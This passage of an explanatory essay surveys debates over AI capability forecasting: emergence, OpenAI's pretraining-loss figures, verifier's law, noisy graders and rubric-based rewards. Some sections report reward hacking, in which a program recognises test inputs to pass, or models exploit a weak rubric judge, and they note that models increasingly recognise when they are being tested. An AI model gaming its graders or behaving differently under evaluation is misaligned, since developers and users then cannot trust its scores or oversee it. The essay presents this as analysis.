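Krakauer and colleagues, who include complexity scientists at the Santa Fe Institute, think AI researchers misuse the word "emergence". In physics, a property is emergent when a system can be described in a new and simpler way that leaves out most of the detail. For example, engineers can predict how water will flow through a pipe from its pressure and volume without tracking its molecules. This kind of emergence doesn't have to be sudden or surprising.

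Krakauer and colleagues also doubt the comparison between a jump in a model's score and a phase transition, such as water freezing. Physicists can vary the temperature alone, but "scale" combines a huge quantity of human writing with billions of parameters, and training adjusts each parameter individually. They compare this to writing software. A program may do nothing useful until someone adds the last piece, but nobody would call its sudden success emergent.

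In their view, researchers who claim emergence would have to find a new, simpler structure inside the network and show that it produces the skill. One candidate is the internal representation of the board that researchers found in OthelloGPT, a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. But a later study described what the network had learned as a large collection of separate rules of thumb, and there is only weak evidence that the network uses this representation to choose moves.

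A sudden rise in a score shows a new skill only if the model isn't recalling answers from its training text and if smaller models really lack the skill. Krakauer and colleagues say nobody has conclusively verified either assumption. Some of the apparent jumps may also come from steady improvement in how well models use the examples in a prompt, or from post-training that teaches larger models to follow instructions.

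Still, a developer needs to know if the next model will be able to break into computer networks, whether or not that skill counts as emergent. Krakauer and colleagues offer no way to forecast such skills, and they say nobody knows in advance which tasks models will manage simply by getting larger.

### OpenAI's figures

Until late 2026, outsiders had few ways to compare the losses of leading models with their skills. In November, OpenAI published the loss of its main models since GPT-3.5, measured on held-out code from its own codebase. Pachocki chose this dataset because OpenAI relies on it most to judge its progress in pretraining. He described what the models could do at several points on the scale:

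| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Skills Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Major advances in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| About 0.68 to 0.70 (expected) | 2.0 | Further major skills, not yet known |

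The skills on this list differ far more than the losses do. The typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives the right token is about 37% at a loss of 0.99 and about 47% at 0.76, and it would be about 50% at 0.69. A forecaster who knew in 2022 that this probability would rise by ten percentage points could hardly have inferred that the model would go from holding a conversation to solving research problems in mathematics.

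Pachocki writes in the post that OpenAI had included open mathematics problems in its model tests for more than a year. When it moved to a model with a loss of about 0.76, solutions began to appear one after another in a single Slack thread, including some to questions that people at the company had long thought about. He suggests that pretraining research could see a similar rush of discoveries as soon as 2027.

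He concedes that it was not clear beforehand that these skills would appear at these losses. He doesn't know what will appear at losses between 0.68 and 0.70, and says OpenAI may not be testing for it yet. As side effects, he expects that current methods of checking a model's behaviour will work less well and that models will more often recognise when someone is testing them. This is partly why he wants companies to agree on common limits on development.

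Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning about the dangers of AI, said in response to the chart that nobody had predicted which skills would fall where on its vertical axis. Pachocki agrees, but he still thinks the loss is the best available measure of general intelligence because test scores go out of date. The tests used for GPT-2 and GPT-3 were largely saturated by the time of GPT-4, while the loss kept falling and stayed informative.

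Pachocki lists four weaknesses of the loss as a measure: its lowest possible value is unknown, it is far removed from any real task, it is hard to compare between companies that use different data, and it misses improvements made outside pretraining. The strongest evidence against using the loss to forecast skills comes from those improvements.

### Equal losses and unequal models

Mowshowitz noticed that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have nearly equal losses, and that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar losses. The later model in each pair is far more capable. Anthropic then gave numbers for similar cases.

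Kaplan (2026) replied to Pachocki in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, was the lead author of the 2020 scaling-law study, so he has good reason to value the loss. He calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But the loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage he says teaches models to solve science problems and write code.

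Kaplan compared losses with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. The figures for four OpenAI models appear in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his reply:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
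| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of these models, but o3 scores 12 points higher on the index. The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by only 0.002, yet o3 scores 22 points higher. The larger drop in loss from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5 came with a gain of only 10 points. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 also had almost the same loss, while their index scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

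Pachocki has a possible answer. He thinks pretraining creates a model's abilities and later training brings them out. The observation that GPT-4 could already use written reasoning steps productively led OpenAI to build reasoning models such as o1. On this view, the gain from GPT-4o to o3 was already available in the pretrained model, and the loss indicates how much ability later training could bring out, not what a given released model can do.

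This is plausible but hard to test, because people learn that an ability was latent only when someone brings it out. It also doesn't help forecasters much. If models with a loss of about 0.90 can score anywhere from 127 to 149, a developer who knows the next model's loss still has to guess how much of its ability later training will bring out, and 149 may not be the maximum.

These results are consistent with Lourie and colleagues' limited claim that pretrained models with the same loss and the same training data have the same skills. OpenAI's released models differ in post-training and probably in training data as well. The comparison shows that the claim is far from covering the products that companies sell.

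### How reliable the figures are

The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's curve, flat for several years and then steep, might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but accepts it is possible, partly because OpenAI says it has only a small amount of held-out data.

The change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o is another possible source of error, since OpenAI may not have corrected for it. If the new tokenizer cut the same code into 5% fewer tokens, the loss of an equally good model would rise from 0.91 to about 0.96. GPT-4o's 0.904 would then be a real improvement on GPT-4, and part of the flat stretch would be a result of the tokenizer change. The comparison of GPT-4o, o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 would still hold, because all four came after the change.

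Comparisons of loss between companies are usually less fair, but Microsoft was able to compare one of its models fairly with one of OpenAI's. With OpenAI's permission, it tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's files and reported a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Both companies use the same tokenizer, so the losses are directly comparable. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that companies with different tokenizers might have to report bits per byte instead.

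Microsoft's result could help test whether the loss determines a model's skills. Two companies whose base models have nearly the same loss on code could give both models the same tests in mathematics, languages and cybersecurity. Large differences in the scores would show how much the loss on one kind of text leaves out. A low loss also doesn't guarantee correct answers, as Google DeepMind researchers cautioned in PYMNTS's report. A model can lower its loss by predicting the mistakes people commonly make.

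In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed OpenAI's data for METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities. They fitted two connected straight lines to the pretraining losses by date. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.80 to 0.76 would take almost two years at the earlier rate and about three months at the later one.

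So even the loss can surprise a forecaster who extrapolates by date, because companies can suddenly increase their compute and researchers can find better training methods. This doesn't contradict the scaling laws, which relate the loss to compute, model size and data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, said he would like to see the same plot with training compute on the horizontal axis. That would help separate gains due to more compute from gains due to better methods.

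The acceleration may have fairly ordinary causes. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. It could then use the computing capacity it had built up for several larger runs in quick succession. gw treats this as the default explanation and doesn't claim to have proved it. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute and only a smaller part to automation, although AI has made meaningful contributions to the design of its most recent models.

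### Matching skills to losses after the fact

Pachocki's list of skills is weak evidence that the loss causes them. He had a few years of models and many skills to choose from, so he could always have found a notable one that appeared near each point. If models had learned to solve open mathematics problems at a loss of 0.85, the list would look just as convincing.

Between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, OpenAI also improved its reinforcement learning and its use of chain-of-thought reasoning. A skill that depended entirely on those methods would still have appeared in models with a lower loss, because those models were newer. Among the four OpenAI models in Kaplan's comparison, most of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 had nothing to do with the loss.

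These weaknesses affect the sceptics' case too. If the link between skills and losses in OpenAI's list is loose, the list can't show that skills arrive suddenly at particular losses. Mathematical ability may have improved steadily for a year and become noticeable only when the models started solving problems that mathematicians cared about. The lack of correct forecasts doesn't prove that forecasting is impossible either, because few people had written down forecasts specific enough to be proved right or wrong.

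Some broad skills have followed the loss closely. In 2020, Google researchers asked people to judge whether replies from their chatbot Meena were sensible and specific, and the ratings rose almost in a straight line as perplexity fell. Raschka is struck by how well the loss still tracks people's impressions of model quality. Overall quality may be easier to forecast from the loss than any one skill, because both average over many abilities.

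OpenAI could test the link more directly by giving the same post-training to two base models, one with a loss of 0.80 and one with 0.76, and then testing both on the same open mathematics problems. If only the second solved them, the loss would be a much better explanation than it is now. Before it reaches 0.70, the company could also fix a list of unsolved problems and forecast how many the new model will solve. Pachocki's current forecast, that major new skills will appear at about that level, would be hard to disprove because almost any new model can do something earlier ones could not.

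## The case that skills improve in order of how easily they can be checked

Much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3, two models with almost the same loss, probably came from reinforcement learning, which requires a score for every attempt the model makes. Researchers who hold the third position think this requirement explains which skills improve first. Companies can train a model for a long time on mathematics with answer keys and code with tests, but they can do much less of this training on skills that nobody can score quickly.

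### Verifier's law

Wei gave the idea its best-known form, the "verifier's law", in July 2025. Under this law, the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, and AI will eventually solve every task that is solvable and easy to verify. He reasons that anyone who can verify solutions can build a training environment for reinforcement learning. He lists five properties that make a task trainable. The sudoku, diet and hexagon examples in the table are his, and the table's other examples illustrate his definitions.

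| Property | A task that has it | A task that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone agrees what a good solution is | A sudoku | A wedding speech |
| Checking a solution takes seconds | A program with a test suite | A new diet, which takes years to evaluate |
| Many solutions can be checked at once | Competition answers, marked against a key | Aircraft designs that take turns in one wind tunnel |
| The verdict closely tracks quality | A formal proof, which a proof checker accepts or rejects | A fund manager's skill, judged by one year's returns |
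| Solutions can be ranked from better to worse | Fitting 11 hexagons into the smallest possible larger one | A proof, which is either valid or not |

Most benchmarks lack the last property, but averaging over many right-or-wrong answers makes up for it. His main example of the law is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and searches for better ones. It works on one problem at a time, and its solution to the hexagon problem may be useless for anything else, but that doesn't matter when the problem is unsolved and the answer is valuable. Wei believes AI will solve any solvable problem with all five properties within a few years.

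In another version of the essay, which NOTA6 (2026) reposted on a Chinese technical blog as *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉*, Wei extends the law to physical tasks such as finding the best catalyst for a reaction. He adds that someone must first build a way to measure the results quickly and at scale. He also says that the law does not predict how long AI will take to solve a problem.

Wei offers little evidence for the law. He points out that AI has solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed, and that these are easy to verify. But he also says that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties. So there is no group of popular, hard-to-verify benchmarks to compare them with, and the record would look the same if AI had improved equally at everything.

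### Practice and training attention

Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, reached a similar view in his November 2025 essay *Verifiability* by asking which jobs a new technology automates first. He says that in the 1980s the best predictor was whether someone could write down the steps of the job, which is why computers took over typing and bookkeeping. With neural networks, he says, the best predictor is whether someone can check the result, because a model can then practise the job.

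In Karpathy's account, practice has three requirements. The model must be able to start a new attempt, make many attempts efficiently and receive an automatic reward for each one. Chess meets all three, while negotiating a merger meets none, since the companies can't start over with a different opening offer. For tasks like that, developers have to hope that skill carries over from other training, or use weaker methods such as imitating examples. Karpathy therefore expects creative and strategic work to lag, as well as tasks that need common sense and knowledge of a particular situation.

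A month later, Karpathy (2025) wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* that reinforcement learning against automatic rewards could run for much longer than earlier forms of post-training. It produced so much ability per dollar that companies gave it compute they had meant to use for pretraining. Models stayed about the same size in 2025 while their reinforcement learning runs grew. He calls o1 the first model of this type and says the difference became obvious with o3, which fits the flat losses in Kaplan's comparison.

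By the following April, Karpathy no longer thought that verifiability alone explained the pattern. *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary* (Karpathy, 2026), an AI-written account he posted of a talk he had given, multiplies verifiability by three other factors: how much attention developers give a skill in training, how well the data covers it, and its economic value. For example, GPT-4 may have improved at chess partly because its training data included far more chess. Many easily verified skills probably never entered training because companies saw little money in them.

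This weakens the simple version of the law. Code is easy to check, but it is also among the most valuable things a model can produce, and either fact could explain why models improved at it early. Researchers could separate the two explanations by training a model on a skill that is easy to check but worth little. If the law is right, the model should improve quickly at that skill.

### How a score becomes a skill

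Suppose a model solves a competition problem one time in four. The training software samples eight answers, and the verifier gives a reward of 1 to the two right ones and 0 to the other six. The average reward is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. The software adjusts the parameters to make the tokens in the right answers more probable and those in the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these differences. It repeats this for many thousands of problems.

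Nobody has to show the model a good solution. Karpathy thinks this is why models trained in this way learned to break problems into steps and to go back when a step failed. People could not have written ideal examples, because they didn't know which lines of reasoning would work best for the model.

The method needs an occasional success. If all eight answers are wrong, they get the same reward, and the model learns nothing about which was better. A group of eight has a 90% chance of containing at least one right answer if the model succeeds one time in four, but a 0.8% chance if it succeeds one time in 1,000. A model can therefore improve slowly at a task that is very easy to check, because it is too weak to find a solution by chance. This is one reason pretraining still matters to the third position, and why difficulty as well as ease of checking affects the order in which skills improve.

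Slow checks can hold up training even when there is enough money to run many at once. Suppose training takes 100 rounds of 1,000 attempts, and each round has to finish before the next begins because the model changes in between. If a check takes one second, a single computer can do all 100,000 checks in about 28 hours. If each check takes an expert an hour, at $100 an hour, the checks cost $10 million, but 1,000 experts working side by side can still finish a round in an hour. If each answer is a diet that needs a five-year trial, the 100 rounds take 500 years, however many trials run at once. Wei thinks speed of iteration is the main reason progress has been so much faster in the digital world than in the physical one.

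### Graders that make mistakes

Suppose a grader makes mistakes on a fraction e of answers, whether they are right or wrong. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − e, and a wrong answer earns e. The gap between them is:

(1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e

With a 2% error rate the gap is 0.96, close to a perfect grader's gap of 1. With a 30% error rate it is 0.4. Given one right and one wrong answer, a grader with a 30% error rate scores the right one higher 49% of the time, ties them 42% of the time and scores the wrong one higher 9% of the time. Its individual verdicts are often wrong, but over many attempts training still favours right answers. At a 50% error rate the gap disappears, and above that training favours wrong answers.

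Real graders often make one kind of mistake more than the other. Rule-based checkers may reject a right answer written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 where the key has 1/2, while AI judges tend to accept wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a hybrid in which a rule-based checker marks every answer and a small language model rechecks the ones it rejects. In programming, tests cover only some of the situations a program will encounter. According to *Rate or Fate?* (2026), this problem is worse in harder domains, where tests are sparse and AI models increasingly write them.

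*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of this research, gives a more general formula for the gap:

J = 1 − FP − FN

FP is the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and FN is the share of right answers that it rejects. A grader that accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones has a J of 1 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.6. The average reward is FP for a wrong answer and FP + J for a right one. Comparing answers within a group cancels the FP they share, leaving only J as the training signal.

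The theory in *Rate or Fate?* implies that noise mainly slows learning as long as J is above zero, and its experiments on programming tasks with artificial errors found the expected boundary at zero. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar tolerance for noise in training models to write code. The model's best average score on unit tests was 0.892 when the grader made 5% errors of each kind, 0.869 with 30% errors, and 0.851 with 40%.

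With 50% errors, where the grader is no better than a coin toss, the best score was still 0.781, presumably because the model could do most of the tasks before training. Training with the 30%-error grader achieved about four-fifths of the improvement that the 5%-error grader achieved over the coin toss. All these runs used a single random seed, and some noisier graders did slightly better than more accurate ones, so differences of a point or two mean little.

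Grading errors that a model can exploit are much more dangerous than random ones. Suppose a programming problem is so hard that only one attempt in 100 solves it. Another two pass by a trick, in which the program recognises the test inputs and prints the expected outputs. The grader wrongly accepts only two of the 99 wrong answers, so J is about 0.98, which looks excellent. But training strengthens the trick as much as the real solution. If both become more common at the same rate and all other attempts disappear, the model will use the trick twice as often as it solves the problem.

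So Wei's requirement of low noise is mild for random errors, which a verifier can make quite often, but strict for errors the model can find repeatedly, because even a rare one can ruin the training. Karpathy describes the rewards for mathematics and code as objective and impossible to game, and credits this for the long training runs. His description is roughly true of a numerical answer key but less true of a test suite, because a program can pass every test without doing what the user wanted.

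### Benchmarks and Goodhart's law

Easily checked skills may also advance faster because developers choose to work on the skills they report. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and customers and journalists compare those scores with competitors' scores. Companies therefore have a reason to improve the skills that benchmarks measure, and people tend to build benchmarks for skills that are easy to grade.

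The need for checkable answers restricts people who build hard benchmarks. On a podcast from the research organisation Epoch AI, Greg Burnham, who leads its benchmarking team, discussed a collection of unsolved mathematics problems called FrontierMath: Open Problems. Each problem has to be interesting, unsolved and possible to verify once solved, and its contributor supplies a program that checks solutions. Burnham called these constraints somewhat unnatural and said that finding suitable problems was the bottleneck. An unsolved problem would not qualify if its solution were a new theory with no simple test of correctness.

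MirrorCode, which Epoch AI developed with METR, tests whether a model can rebuild an existing program. The model gets the documentation and can run the original program, but it can't see the source code. It can compare its version's output with the original's any number of times. In early tests, the best systems rebuilt a program of about 16,000 lines, which Tom Adamczewski, the benchmark's main developer, guessed would take an experienced engineer several weeks without AI. He attributes this partly to the precision of the task, which lets a model check how much work remains. The benchmark deliberately doesn't test whether models can decide what is worth building.

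*Benchmarking Real Work*, a post on LessWrong, extends this criticism to all existing evaluations. It argues that they contain too few "fuzzy" tasks, meaning tasks where the goal is unclear or it is hard to tell whether the goal has been met. Long software projects probably contain more of these tasks than short ones, so a measure of how long a task models can complete may overstate their progress on the long tasks that people do.

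Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. A school judged by its exam results may spend its lessons on past papers, and the results then become a worse measure of what its pupils know. Karpathy says he lost trust in benchmarks in 2025 for much the same reason. A benchmark is almost always a verifiable environment, so a company can build training tasks that closely resemble it without using the test questions.

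Some of the resulting improvement is real. A model that practises on thousands of competition-style problems does get better at mathematics, although its score may rise faster than its ability. A skill with no benchmark could also improve without anyone recording it. Both effects make easily checked skills look further ahead than they are, so benchmark progress is poor evidence for the order in which skills improved.

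### When checking costs more than the work

The cost of checking also affects which work companies hand to AI. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) assume that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially as compute and recorded knowledge accumulate. The cost of verifying the result falls much more slowly, because people have limited time, need experience to judge the work and may have to wait to see how it turns out. This widens what they call the measurability gap, the difference between what AI agents can do and what people can afford to check. They conclude that the capacity to verify, more than intelligence, will limit economic growth.

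Their model divides work into four zones:

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone | Runaway risk zone |
| **Hard to automate** | Human artisan zone | Pure tacit zone |

The runaway risk zone worries them most, because a company can gain by skipping the check. Suppose a person would charge $5,000 for a piece of engineering work, an agent can do it for $50, and a proper check would cost $4,500. The company saves $450 with the check and $4,950 without it. Suppose also that one unchecked job in ten contains a fault that causes $60,000 of damage, of which the company pays a fifth. The expected damage is $6,000 per job, more than the saving, but the company's expected share is only $1,200. It is still $3,300 better off without the check, and its customers bear the rest of the damage.

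AI can do some of the checking, but Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI checker may have the same blind spots as the agent. If an agent makes an error in 10% of its jobs, an independent checker that misses one error in ten would leave errors in 1% of all jobs. If half of the agent's errors come from blind spots that the checker shares, the figure rises to 5.5%. Human checkers may also become scarcer, because they gain their expertise by doing routine work early in their careers, and companies are automating that work.

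These conclusions depend on checking remaining expensive, but Catalini and colleagues describe ways to make it cheaper, including tools that condense an agent's behaviour into something an expert can review quickly. The argument is also hard to reconcile with verifier's law. If models can learn only what developers can check, few agents should be good at work that nobody can afford to check, and the runaway risk zone should be small. The zone can be large only if skills carry over from easily checked tasks to others, or if agents become good at producing work that merely looks right.

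### Why a task is hard to check

People call tasks "hard to check" for very different reasons. *LLM’s Verification Problem* (2026) separates tasks that are expensive to verify from those that are subjective, and counts verification as cheap when it takes less effort than solving the problem. Other tasks are hard to check because the result comes late, because the goal was never clear or because nobody can repeat the situation. Money helps with some of these obstacles much more than with others:

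| Obstacle | Example | What more money can do |
|---|---|---|
| Checking takes expert labour | Reviewing a long contract | Pay more experts, or pay them once to write reusable tests |
| The result comes late | A ten-year economic forecast | Build tests from past cases, but not hurry the future |
| The goal is unclear | "Make this app pleasant to use" | Pay someone to define the goal, which removes part of the task |
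| People disagree | The quality of a novel | Collect many opinions and train towards an average taste |
| The situation happens once | Advice to a government in a crisis | Build simulations, which may leave out what mattered |
| Flaws are hidden | A program with a deliberate security hole | Pay for a longer search, without proof that it found everything |

If verifier's law is broadly right, AI models should next improve at tasks that are merely expensive to check, because AI companies can afford to pay experts to write tests or answer keys. The companies are also finding ways to use written marking guides and AI judges where no answer key exists. Progress should be slower on tasks whose results take a long time to arrive, and should go only as far as past cases resemble future ones. Progress is hardest to define for tasks where people disagree about quality.

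Research judgement is hard to check for several of these reasons at once. It may take years to learn whether a project was worth doing, experts often disagree in the meantime, and nobody sees what would have happened if the same people had worked on something else. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* notes that some researchers cite these long feedback loops as a reason to expect AI research assistants to arrive later.

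But the obstacles vary between fields and between decisions. *LLM verification* (2025) notes that an unknown outsider with a breakthrough in mathematics or machine learning can verify it, but that this has been much harder in economics. Within machine learning, a researcher can find out in hours which of two recipes gives a small model the lower loss, but may need years to learn whether a new line of research was worth starting. On Wei's account, AI should become good at the first kind of decision long before the second.

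## The case that hard-to-check skills are improving too

Few researchers dispute that models are better at writing code than at choosing research projects. Those who hold the fourth position question how wide the gap is and how long it will last. People who judge a model's research ideas usually ask only whether an idea is good enough to use, so they may miss progress from terrible ideas to nearly good ones. Developers can also build checks for much of the work that lacks them today.

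### One experiment and twelve models

In *three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, from GPT-3 to GPT-5.6, to reproduce an experiment from *AI Safety via Debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). That paper proposed that people could supervise AI systems by having two of them argue opposite sides in front of a judge. In the experiment, the judge is a small neural network that learns to recognise handwritten digits from only six visible pixels. Two players, both search programs that look ahead through possible moves, take turns revealing pixels of an image. One argues for the true digit and the other for a false one. A correct reproduction needs a properly trained judge and a working game.

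The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction, ran three attempts with each model and counted how many requirements each attempt met. GPT-3's code soon stopped making sense. GPT-3.5 defined the digit classifier correctly but trained it on the wrong kind of image, made the players move at random or made other conceptual mistakes. GPT-4 got neither half of the reproduction right. GPT-4 Turbo wrote placeholder functions instead of the hardest parts, and GPT-4o either did the same or got the search wrong.

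o1 was the first model to build a genuine search and debate game, in one of its three attempts. GPT-4.1 and o3 wrote code that looked mostly correct but contained subtle errors. One was a missing minus sign on the liar's turns, which made the two players cooperate instead of compete. From GPT-5 onwards most attempts substantially reproduced the experiment, and all three of GPT-5.6's did.

Models almost always failed to reproduce the experiment until GPT-5, when they suddenly began to succeed. But the number of requirements they met had been rising since GPT-3.5, about three years earlier.

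The list also suggests why a task can look impossible to check. In 2023 the attempts were so poor that a checker would have found little difference between them, so reinforcement learning would have had no signal to learn from. Once models wrote partial versions, an attempt that met six requirements could have scored higher than one that met four. The researcher concludes that the task was always checkable and that the obstacle was the quality of the attempts.

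This is one task, chosen by the person who wrote the requirements, and it is mostly code. Verifier's law already predicts early progress on such tasks. The debate paper had been public since 2018, so the later models may have seen more discussion of it in their training text. More importantly, the researcher could write the 14 requirements because the right answer was known. Nobody can write such a list for deciding whether a new line of research is worth two years of work. The study shows that a pass-or-fail verdict can hide steady progress, but not that this is happening with research judgement.

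In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden progress without a list of requirements. They ran each model on an expert's solution and measured how well it predicted each next token, giving more weight to informative positions such as rare words. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still give the crucial step a high probability. They tested 18 models on six hard benchmarks, choosing the best combination of measurements on four and testing it on the other two. The resulting ranking of models had a correlation of 0.81 with their real ranking, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss on ordinary web text.

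Developers could apply the same method to a research proposal or a legal brief if an expert had written a good one. But all six benchmarks had answers that someone could grade, which is how Patel and colleagues knew their measurements worked.

### Turning judgement into a reward

Developers can extend reinforcement learning to open-ended work by writing a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer to one particular question, and asking another AI model to judge which criteria an answer meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give each criterion j a weight w and a verdict c, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not:

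reward = Σ w_j c_j / Σ w_j

Suppose the rubric for a medical question has two essential criteria weighted 1.0 each, an important one weighted 0.7 and an optional one weighted 0.3. An answer that meets one essential criterion and the important one scores 1.7/3.0, or about 0.57. An answer key is a rubric with a single criterion.

Gunjal and colleagues used this method to train a model with 7 billion parameters on medical questions. A version in which the judge read the rubric and gave one overall mark worked best. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by doctors, the model trained this way scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose judge gave marks out of ten without a rubric. In a smaller comparison, rubrics that an AI model wrote from reference answers worked as well as rubrics written by people. This matters because a company couldn't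 pay doctors to write criteria for every training question.

However, GPT-4o-mini judged both the training answers and the test. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), a group that overlaps with Gunjal's, show why that is a problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and compared its verdicts with those of three much stronger models. The training reward kept rising while the scores from the stronger models levelled off. Of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly marked as met, the stronger judges unanimously rejected 39% early in the medical training and 65% by the end. Often the answer had met only half of a two-part criterion.

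A better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, kept this figure between 15% and 21% in medicine, with no upward trend. But the model trained with this judge did worse than the original when the three strong models compared the two models' answers without the rubric. They preferred the original on 78.4% of questions, although they preferred the trained model on 85.8% when they used the rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics were lopsided. About 90% of the weight was on things an answer should contain and less than 9% on things it should avoid. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should contain. The trained model wrote longer answers that contained more claims, including more false ones. Their evidence is a correlation, and they did not test whether rebalancing the rubrics would fix the problem.

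In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) tried the method on work much closer to research judgement. An AI model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and ten criteria that a good plan should meet. A second model saw only the goal and wrote a plan of up to 750 words, which a frozen copy of the second model graded against the criteria. The copy can be a useful grader because it sees the criteria and the writer doesn't.

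They then asked 25 machine-learning researchers to compare plans from the trained and original models for 100 goals, with three researchers judging each goal. The researchers preferred the trained model's plans in 70% of comparisons and gave them an average mark of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 7.3 for the original model's. They found the trained model's plans more thorough but usually less feasible. A panel of AI judges also scored machine-learning plans from a model trained only on medical papers 15% higher than the original model's.

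This is good evidence that training can improve a skill that has no answer key, though the gain was modest and nobody carried out the plans. People also supplied the goals, so the experiment tested planning but not the choice of what to study. Goel and colleagues ran into the same problem as Mahmoud's group. After about 120 steps of training, the grader's scores kept rising but a stronger model's scores stopped keeping pace, so they used the version from step 100. A company training the strongest model in the world would have no stronger model to check the grader's scores against, so it would need human experts to decide when to stop.

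Other researchers are working on fixes. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a method that ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that the criteria keep changing. It also proposes correcting faulty criteria before training begins. *Extending RLVR to Open-Ended Tasks via Verifiable Multiple-Choice Reformulation* (2025) avoids rubrics by turning open-ended tasks into multiple-choice questions, which a simple program can grade.

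### Asking experts to compare

Experts can often say which of two reports is better without being able to define a good report. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, relies on such comparisons. It covers 44 mostly computer-based occupations, including editors and compliance officers, from the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own work into 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours on average. Another expert in the same occupation then ranks the model's work against a human professional's without being told which is which.

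Each comparison takes an expert over an hour. For the main results, three experts graded each of three attempts at 220 tasks, making 1,980 comparisons per model. Expert grading is affordable for a test, but far too slow and expensive to use for rewarding every attempt in training. An automated grader agreed with the experts 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the experts themselves.

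OpenAI reports the share of comparisons in which the model's work was at least as good as the professional's. GPT-4o scored 13.7%, and GPT-5, released about 15 months later, scored nearly three times as much, according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest score in the first set of results, 47.6%, and the best model in a later set reached about 74%. Because ties count in the model's favour, a model exactly as good as the professionals would score somewhat above 50%.

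These gains are large for work that no program can mark reliably, and they are hard to explain if models improve only where an answer key exists. But progress has not been uniform. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) runs its own version of the test and gives models Elo ratings, a scale borrowed from chess. In June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 led with 1,890 points. In September, on a revised version, GPT-6 Astra scored about 45 points below OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which means Astra would win about 44% of comparisons against Sol. Yet Astra beat Sol by 69% to 60% on a test of business workflows. Astra took about half as many turns per GDPval task, so it may have scored lower there because it did less work on each one.

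GDPval gives models precise instructions, all the files they need and one attempt at each task. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. The test also leaves out work that depends on talking to colleagues or on knowledge nobody has written down. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) calls predicting automation from such benchmarks fundamentally flawed.

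Research judgement needs its own tests, which are still at an early stage. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) uses 92 comparisons to ask models which of several AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. *TastyBench* asks models to predict which papers will gather citations fastest. Models close to the frontier did badly on this test, but the *TastyBench* researchers suspect that citation speed is a poor measure of research taste.

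### Whether practice on checkable tasks carries over

If practice on mathematics also made models better at advising a patient or planning an experiment, developers would have less need for rubrics. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this with a base model of 4 billion parameters. Each version practised on 5,000 prompts with the same training algorithm. Some versions practised on competition mathematics and others on open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a verifier with an answer key or from a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. All scores are percentages, and the chat scores are the share of comparisons the model won against another model's answers, with an AI judge:

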